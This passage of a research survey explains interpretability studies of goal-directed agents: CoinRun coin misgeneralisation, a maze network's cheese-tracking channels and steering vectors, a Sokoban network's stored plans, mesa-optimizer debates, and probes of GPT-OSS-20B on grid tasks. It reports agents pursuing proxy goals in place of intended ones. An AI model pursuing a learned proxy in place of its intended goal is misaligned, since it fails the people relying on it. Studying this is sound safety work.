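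Coins generally raised the estimate, and enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. The method also explained errors, such as a single-frame jump in the estimate from 95% to 98% when the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. To test their interpretation, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised it to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

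These results don't establish that the agent was after the coin. When the researchers who moved the coin tested this same network in their own, slightly different version of the game, it also went to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin. Hilton and colleagues had already pointed to the difficulty, which is that a coin and a long wall appear together at the end of every ordinary level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training does little to favour either, but the attributions will look quite different.

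*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested the effects of the coin and the end wall separately, and examined the critic separately from the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. A gradient map of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, though according to the paper, the map alone could not rule out some role for the coin. The critic had apparently learned to use the wall as a proxy for the coin.

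The experimenters then made the end wall passable. The critic's value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an actor with the same stand-in should have stopped there or gone back after passing through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The actor's stand-in was the direction "right", which a map can't highlight because it isn't an object. A map of this agent's value estimate highlights the wall, even though the agent runs straight through it. An agent's sensitivity to something therefore doesn't prove that the agent seeks it, and an agent can pursue something that no map shows.

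Running right might look more like a reflex than a goal. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralisation is meant to exclude reflexes. It requires that the agent earn little reward in the new environment, and that its path be more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following a fixed table of responses. The experimenters tested the definition on scripted paths through a grid. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that always led to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered until it reached a memorised route. They did not apply the calculation to CoinRun, where it would be impractical.

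The same paper found agents pursuing other stand-ins for the rewarded goal. Agents trained to open chests in mazes with few keys went out of their way to collect every key once keys were plentiful, including keys they had no use for. Some even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they already had. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

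### Predicting which goal an agent learns

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made CoinRun agents much less likely to miss it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why such levels matter. If total reward always lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from a stand-in, an agent that pursues only the stand-in loses at most α in reward on average. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible score, so if α is no larger than ε, training can end with an agent that ignores the coin.

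Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead, which for a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

the best expected reward that any policy π′ could earn in that level, minus what π earns. An adversary keeps choosing the levels where regret is highest. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret wherever the coin is out of place, so it meets more and more of those levels until it stops ignoring it. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mix of the available levels. In their grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralisation better than standard training, but sometimes still failed. The approach needs a supply of telling levels and a reward that is correct in them, which a designer who hasn't anticipated the problem may not have.

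In 2021 the aim was to show that goal misgeneralisation happens. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict which goal will emerge. They trained more than 100 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, and many of these agents had a second stage of training with another shape or colour. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never had to choose between, and gave each object a single score per agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

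Shape usually guided these choices more than colour did, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so neither preference is universal. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features they had learned to favour in the first, even when the second goal lacked those features. These earlier preferences also weakened new ones. For example, an agent trained on a black cross and then on a red cross is drawn more strongly to crosses, and less to red, than if the first object had had a different shape. Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of these effects that uses only the training history, not the network's activations. It also predicts the preferences produced by kinds of training sequence it was not fitted to.

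## A maze-solving network and the location of the cheese

The CoinRun agents that missed the coin had learned to run right, and a goal like that is hard to look for inside a network. The researchers who moved the coin also trained agents on mazes where a mouse searches for cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, found activations that track the cheese's location, and redirected the mouse by changing them. As far as they knew, they were the first to pinpoint a goal inside a trained policy network.

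### Cheese or corner

The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. It receives a picture of the whole maze and chooses whether the mouse moves up, down, left or right or stays put. It has no memory, so it cannot carry a plan from one move to the next. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares.

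The original researchers had trained 15 such networks, each with the cheese in a different-sized region at the top right. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this mouse sometimes goes to it, sometimes heads for the top-right corner, and occasionally does neither. The informative mazes are those with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. In 5,239 runs through such mazes, all with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

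Someone who always guessed "cheese" would therefore be right in 71.4% of these mazes. A logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, was right in 82.4% using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance grew. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

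The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is surprising, because only the number of steps should matter to a mouse trying to arrive quickly. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse pursue it. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the others. The two distances from the decision square are strongly correlated, and when the team repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, more steps made the mouse less likely to pursue the cheese in all 13, but a greater straight-line distance did so in only nine.

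Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which one prevails. They had expected something like this from shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences on its decisions, each active in particular circumstances. In the discussion of an earlier blog post on the work, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), Turner, who supervised the project, argued that no single goal fits. Going to the corner would often have missed the cheese even in training, and the trained mouse does not reliably go to the cheese.

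Even saying that the mouse seeks the cheese and the top-right corner is a simplification, because it often stops short of the corner. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) removed both cheese and walls, and found a clear preference for the top right only near the edges of the maze. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, however, Trim and Grayston (2024) found that the corner did attract the mouse in individual mazes. In one maze with the cheese at the bottom left, for example, the network gave a 69% probability to moving right.

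The order of learning may explain the mixture. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) tentatively suggests that the network first learned to go to the corner, then began to adjust towards the cheese, and that training stopped before the older habit had gone. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, later observed such a sequence in a similar grid world, where the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the corner region, taking the cheese if it could on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, its regret dropped sharply and a measure of the policy's complexity rose. Training put less pressure on the maze network to complete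 the sequence, because its cheese was never far from the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each cell of a grid corresponds roughly to one part of the image. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 cells, or 32,768 activations. Grietzer looked through these channels while moving the cheese. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. Setting the channel to zero made the mouse slightly less inclined to seek cheese and had no other visible effect. The team visually identified 11 channels that track the cheese.

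They hypothesized that these channels influence the mouse only by carrying the location of the cheese. To test this, they copied the activations of the 11 channels from a run on a second maze into a run on the first. If the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, the mouse should behave as before, even though the walls differ. If it is in different places, the mouse should behave as if the cheese had moved to where it is in the second maze.

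In 200 mazes, patching from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases. Patching from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%, so the channels must also carry a little information about something other than the cheese.

As a control, the team patched 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the mouse's move probabilities across every free square of 30 mazes.

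| Channels patched | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was in a different place, but the difference was modest. Patching them also changed the mouse's behaviour more than patching random channels did, even when the cheese hadn't moved. Turner had expected a clearer result. The team suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour, and noted that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

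### Redirecting the mouse

If later layers use channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false activation there should send the mouse to the wrong place. Mini and colleagues set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5, at the cell corresponding to a square they chose. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

They scored each target square s_t by

P(s_t) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t),

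where s₀ is the starting square, t is the number of steps on the direct path, and each π is the probability that the mouse takes the next step along it. The root turns the product into a typical probability per step, so that the score doesn't penalise distant squares merely for being distant. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These scores are less impressive than they look. A mouse with a probability of 0.65 at every step has only about a 1% chance of completing a ten-step path without a wrong move or a pause.

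The edits worked best near the route from the start to the top-right corner. Turner guessed, without measuring, that in the largest mazes they would succeed about half the time for the top left and 14% of the time for the bottom right. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to matter only in some parts of the maze.

Real cheese attracted the mouse to a square more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. Alternatively, one artificially high number may be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces.

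### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other method required no knowledge of individual channels. They ran the network with the mouse on its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with cheese, at the same middle layer, to get a "cheese vector". For example, activations of (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without would give a vector of (1, 1). They subtracted this vector from the layer's activations at every step the mouse took.

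On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. Once the mouse moves, the activations change and the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to have this effect. In 100 mazes, it still greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the cheese vector was not simply damaging the network.

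Adding the vector had almost no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtracting it stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, whereas adding it repeats information the network already has. Two observations support this. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, and in many mazes the altered network behaves exactly as if there were no cheese. In a few mazes it doesn't, so his explanation is incomplete.

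A second vector has a similar asymmetry. The team extended a maze so that the mouse could reach the extreme top right, and took the difference in activations between the extended maze and the original. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not reduce its tendency to go there. Turner found that combining the two vectors made the mouse ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

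### Where the cheese is and whether the mouse wants it

A reader of the blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation has to be built from operations that are not themselves motivational. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the whole chain of computation that attracts the mouse to a location, normally the cheese's. On this view, changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is is one way to change its motivation.

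The reader's description fits the channels themselves better. A network trained to flee from cheese would also have to track it, and a wrong location in its channels would change which way it fled. An agent's mistake about what is where can also look like a strange desire. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, an agent with 250 million weights that plays Minecraft. When they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under some leaves, the agent punched him to death in roughly 30% of episodes, apparently because it took him for a tree trunk.

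The patching experiments also distinguish the cheese's location from how strongly it attracts the mouse. When the team copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the top right, the mouse usually ignored the copied location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. The channels carried a location in both cases, so later layers must help determine whether the mouse goes to it. The result of adding the cheese vector also suggests that location and attraction are separate. If the vector encoded the strength of the attraction, adding it should have made the mouse go to the cheese more often, but it did not. An increase was possible, since the mouse missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a decision square.

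Other studies have since examined the network's later layers. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* trained probes to detect whether a maze contained cheese, and they succeeded at nearly every layer, wherever the mouse stood. At the layer with the 11 channels, a probe needed only a single activation. But the cheese changed the mouse's moves only when the mouse was close to it. The cheese's effect on the later layers also faded with distance, becoming small once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. This effect was strongest in the layer that feeds the network's value estimate, which makes that layer a natural place to look for an evaluative representation. These results are correlations from mazes without walls, and the study did not edit that layer to see what would change.

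*Localizing goal misgeneralization* intervened on the last convolutional layer, where many channels correspond to directions. High activity in channel 121 means "go up". When the cheese was in its training region and the mouse was at a decision square, high activity almost always meant that the cheese was up the path. When the cheese was elsewhere and the channel was highly active, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, although that path led to the cheese in only 39% of cases and to the corner in the rest. Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in mazes with the cheese at the bottom right. By this layer, the network has converted the cheese's location into a tendency to move in some direction, and the tendency to head for the corner acts through the same channel.

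The network may still be selective about which locations it keeps. *High-level interpretability* (2023) compared a cheese-seeking network with a corner-seeking one and an untrained one. In the middle and later layers, probes located the cheese better in the cheese-seeking network than in the other two. They located an irrelevant red gem about as well in the cheese-seeking network as in the untrained one. What a network tracks is therefore a clue to what it uses to choose its moves, but the paper acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish an objective from other information used in the same choice.

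The mouse's training offers no way to make that distinction, because cheese was the only object in the maze and was always worth a reward of 10. A better test would use a network trained with both cheese and something harmful, each in varying places. If the same channels marked both objects in the same way, they would encode location alone, and the difference between approach and avoidance would have to arise elsewhere in the network. Brown and Young used a setup closer to this in 2026, training some of their maze agents with a second, worthless object in view, but they studied only how those agents behaved.

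## A Sokoban-playing network and its stored plan

Unlike the maze-solving mouse, a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban carries activations over from one move to the next. Researchers have found that these activations contain a map of pushes and steps the agent has yet to make.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets by walking into them. The version most used in research has four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also make the level unsolvable if the box then blocks the way to the others. An agent loses a small amount for every step and 1 point for each box it pushes off a target. It gains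 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, so a push that gains 1 point can prevent it from gaining the 10.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced a network design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which plays Sokoban well. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, and each cell of a channel corresponds to one square of the board. It is also recurrent, so it keeps a hidden state from one move to the next. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a "tick". Each layer has 32 channels, so the hidden state has 96 in total.

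The DRC's designers did not build in a planning procedure. Some game-playing systems, such as MuZero, have a component that predicts the result of a move and a search routine that uses the predictions to compare sequences of moves. The DRC has neither and is trained only by reward, yet it rivals MuZero at Sokoban. It also solves more levels when experimenters make it stand still for the first few steps, which gives it extra ticks but no new information. This looks like planning, although a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

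### The plan that probes decode

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the side from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can be "never".

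Each probe read only one layer's 32 activations at a given square. In the second layer, the box probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses, was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions. The agent probe scored about 0.82. A probe given the board itself, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored at most 0.42 for boxes. Bush and colleagues also tried to decode what the agent would do one to ten steps ahead, but did little better than their baseline. The network stores what will happen at each square, with no linear record of the order.

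When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its decoded plan came steadily closer to what it later did. In one set of levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, and three when it was 14 squares long. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

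Agents sometimes gain this time without an experimenter's help. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that their DRC often walks in circles early in a level, and that its decoded plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times.

Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether the agent uses it. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. With random vectors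 of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. Without waiting, the agent solved none of 200 corridor levels, but suitable edits to its plan enabled it to solve many of them.

The same paper gives preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent built on a different kind of network. It leaves open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan. A DRC playing Sokoban is an unusually favourable case, because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route and the DRC can store the route in its grid-shaped memory.

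### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. In their DRC(3,3), individual channels stand for directions. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the agent will push a box right from that square when one is there. They inspected all 96 channels and sorted them by hand.

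| Channels | Number | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes (3 up, 6 down, 5 left, 6 right) |
| Agent movement | 10 | Future steps (3 up, 2 down, 1 left, 4 right) |
| Combined path | 29 | Movements in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets, some also of boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing the researchers could interpret |

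The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover steps ten to fifty. This division matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened, and the second push then moves to a short-term channel.

### How a route grows, stops and disappears

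The network builds its routes with kernels, the filters of its convolutional layers. Kernels that read the picture of the board first activate a few path-channel cells beside the boxes, the agent and the targets. Other kernels, which connect the hidden state to its own next version, then lengthen these fragments. For a "box right" channel, their effect is roughly

r′(x) = a · r(x − 1) + b · r(x + 1) + (signals from walls, boxes and targets),

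where r(x) is the channel's activation at position x along a row, r′(x) is the updated value, and a and b are positive weights. The first term extends a route forwards. If a box will leave square 3 to the right, it will arrive at square 4, so square 4 becomes active too. The second term extends a route backwards from a target. Since a route can grow from both ends at once, the two halves can meet in the middle.

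Turning requires kernels that pass activation from one direction's channels to another's. These kernels have smaller weights than those for going straight, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop the route from growing through them.

The same kernels also remove dead ends. A negative value at the end of a route spreads back along it, as a positive value would, and weakens each square in turn. On one 20-by-20 board, a route growing backwards from the target went up past a junction, turned right and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back from the wall until the other branch at the junction became stronger, and this new branch met the route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

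When two routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small initial lead can decide which direction wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "down" has an activation of 1.0 and "right" 0.9, and that each loses half of the other's value at every update. They become 0.55 and 0.40, then 0.35 and 0.13, then 0.29 and −0.05. In the real network, each direction also reinforces itself, so the winner's activation does not shrink like this. This winner-takes-all wiring appeared after about 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

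### Two routes on one board

One of the paper's test boards has two equally good routes from a box to a target. In a compact version, the box is in the top left corner of an open 3-by-3 area and the target is in the bottom right. Each arrow shows which direction's channels become active at that square.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Box: ↓ and → | → | ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↓ | | ↓ |
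| Row 3 | → | → | Target |

One route goes down and then right, and the other goes right and then down. They conflict only at the box's square, where the network has to choose the first push. On the paper's board, both routes were visible by the second tick, with nearly equal activations for "down" and "right" at the box. The kernels kept extending both routes while the two directions suppressed each other. By the sixth tick, "down" had won, because its channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the channels for "right" do. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions in a similar test, both routes stayed active.

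The network then turns the plan for the box into a move for the agent. To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it and step down. An "agent down" channel therefore copies the "box down" pattern one square higher, and the agent-movement channels extend a path from the agent to that square. Four next-action channels, one for each direction, cancel everything except the planned move at the agent's current square. Four more channels spread the result over the whole grid, and the network's final layers use them to select the move.

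### How much the account explains

Taufeeque and colleagues first checked whether the path channels hold the plan. At each step, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not account for the difference.

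The researchers then edited channels at 10,000 moments of play to change the agent's next move.

| What they edited | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Box probe from the 2024 study | 82.5% |
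| Agent probe from the 2024 study | 20.7% |

The scores near 100% are the least surprising, because those channels lie just before the output. The 86.3% score for box movements is stronger evidence about the plan, though the measure is generous, since an edit counts as a success if it can produce at least one of the alternative moves. On the 2024 study's stricter measure, which averaged over the alternatives, the box probe scored 49.3%. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. The agent probe also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, so its low score illustrates the difference between information that can be decoded from the network and information that the network uses.

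These percentages do not measure how much of the network's behaviour the account explains, because an edit can succeed even if the researchers do not know why the network made its original choice. They cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent by a single square sometimes changes the route it takes. However, four more networks, trained separately, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions. The researchers also used the account to repair a failure on boards much larger than those in training, where routes faded before their two ends met. Strengthening the relevant kernels by 20% let the network solve some levels of up to 40 by 40 squares.

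### What the network represents as important

The network represents targets, obstacles and routes, and its routes include intermediate aims, such as the square where the agent must stand to push a box. The cheese-tracking channels in the maze network represent less, since they hold a location but no route to it. But the researchers identified no channel in the Sokoban network for the final goal of having every box on a target. That goal is implicit in the kernels, which start routes at boxes and targets and connect them.

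Bush and colleagues found that the network formed routes from boxes to targets even in levels with no agent on the board, where nothing could move. In some of these levels the plan later vanished, and they could not explain why. The network also formed connected plans for five or six boxes, although it had trained only with four.

The network doesn't choose between routes in quite the way the reward favours. Each step reduces the reward, so shorter routes are better, and the network normally finds them because they connect sooner. To separate length from speed of connection, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each with two squares still to fill. The network chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it arrived. When the longer route had three squares to fill and the shorter one had two, the network chose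 the shorter one. In ordinary play, the first route to connect is usually also the shortest, so training did little to teach the network the difference. The CoinRun agents learned to run right under similar conditions, but the Sokoban network's discrepancy is mostly harmless.

### Is this internal optimisation?

Researchers call a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. The term dates from 2019 and reflects a concern that such a system could reason well towards a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer. They compare its path activations to a value estimate, because targets contribute positive activation, obstacles contribute negative activation, and the network chooses the route with the stronger activation. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering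 a neural network that plans*, they more cautiously describe "sort of a value function".

Whether the network searches depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They concluded then, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this, because they found neither several plans at once nor a value for each. The board with two routes now provides evidence of several plans at once, since both routes were active together. Whether the network assigns each plan a value is still in doubt. A route's strength reflects whether it is blocked and how quickly it connects, which is a crude evaluation, but the experiment with the 13-square route shows that strength does not always reflect how good the outcome is.

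The network therefore searches towards an objective, but only in a narrow sense. It generates candidate routes, discards those that fail and keeps one that works. The objective is part of this procedure, so there is no separate setting that a researcher could change from "fill every target" to "leave one empty". An earlier post from the same research group, *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, similarly describes a simpler network as a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points in a maze, but notes that the range of goals it can optimise for is very limited. Another post by the group, *Pacing Outside the Box: RNNs Learn to Plan in Sokoban*, calls the DRC a mesa-optimizer but doubts that it would behave as a utility maximiser.

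For comparison, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the chess program Leela that proposes a move in a single pass, without the program's usual search. On difficult puzzles that it solves correctly, the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important to its choice of first move. Patching that square's activations in a middle layer lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other squares, excluding those with an obvious role, would have reduced it only to about 37%. A probe could also identify the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

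This shows that the chess network looks ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that it does, and that it processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override this look-ahead when the network chooses a move. The chess network learned by imitating the results of an explicit search, whereas the Sokoban network learned only from rewards, so the Sokoban result is the stronger evidence that reward alone can produce planning.

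## A language model finding its way across a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights. Their prompt told it to reach a square marked G in as few moves as possible, and they then searched its activations for a map of the grid and a plan. The task was comparable to the Sokoban network's, but that network learned its task from reward. GPT-OSS-20B was not trained for the task, so any goal it had came from the instructions and from whatever it had learned before.

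### The grids and the moves

At each step, the model receives the current grid as text, writes out some reasoning and outputs a direction. In the text, # marks a wall, an underscore marks open floor, A marks the model's position and G marks the goal. Each square is one token. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six wall densities, from an open room to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination of width and density and ran the model ten times on each grid. They used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes, so they could mark every move as right or wrong.

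The model was shown the whole grid because hiding parts of it caused failures that were hard to interpret. When some squares were hidden, GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and known dead ends, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, backtracked needlessly.

When the model was given the whole grid, it was less accurate on harder routes. The share of correct moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference.

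When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. It might have favoured that side of the grid anyway, so this figure should be compared with how often it took the same route when no key was there. The paper gives only the average overlap between its routes in matched grids with and without the key, which was 65.6%, and some of the difference between those routes reflects ordinary variation from run to run.

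Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, since collecting keys is common in games. The association could also have come from the prompt, which included an explanation that keys open doors and an instruction to fetch the key if a door blocked the model's path. Repeating the test without that passage would help separate the two explanations.

### Decoding a map

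Arghal and colleagues tested what the model represents about the grid by recording its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it began to reason. These tokens only mark the start of the model's turn, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens through attention. A probe takes these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicts whether that square holds a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. Repeating this for every square produces a map of the grid.

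On grids 11 squares wide, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 75.7% for a small non-linear network and 39.1% for a linear probe, while its chart shows 74.7% and 31.6%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the comparison is weak evidence for this. The linear probe adds up weighted activations and weighted coordinates, so on any one grid it can only divide the map with straight lines, into at most one unbroken patch for each kind of square. It could not reproduce an empty room with walls on all four sides, even if the activations listed every wall.

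The non-linear maps are blurred. On the 15-wide grids, the probe labelled 87% of the true goal squares as "goal", but it gave that label to about twelve squares per map, and only 7% of the squares it labelled were the goal. The single most likely square was the true goal on 80% of the 7-wide grids and 20% of the 15-wide ones. On average, it was less than two squares from the goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was weaker on walls, missing about three in ten on all but the smallest grids.

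After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares found fell from 83% to 56%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the general layout towards the next move. The model can still get the layout from the grid in its prompt. The activations also keep some information about the goal, since probes for the number of steps to the goal were off by about three steps both before and after reasoning.

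### Wrong moves and mistaken beliefs

An agent can pursue a goal and still make a wrong move because of a mistaken belief, like a man who wants bread and walks to the bakery without knowing it is closed. Everitt and colleagues had allowed for limited ability when they measured goal-directedness, and Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for mistaken beliefs as well. At each step, they decoded the model's map of the grid from before its reasoning, took the most likely squares as the positions of the agent and the goal, and computed the shortest route between them on that map. If a move was wrong in the real grid but right on the decoded map, they counted it as consistent with a mistaken belief.

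| Grid width | Moves right in the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column, the share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map, averages 57.9%. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial fraction of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This explanation covers the smallest share of wrong moves in mazes, where the model failed most often. A third of its moves there were wrong, and only 37.4% of those were right on the decoded map, compared with 88.4% in the most open grids that had any walls.

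Errors in the probe could produce the same pattern. Suppose G is two squares to the right of the agent with a wall in between, and the model moves right and hits the wall. If the probe missed the wall, the move is correct on the decoded map and looks like the result of a mistaken belief, even if the model had represented the wall. A wrong move can also easily fit a slightly inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four directions are often correct on an open grid. Comparing the moves with maps that have the same amount of error in random places would show how often this happens.

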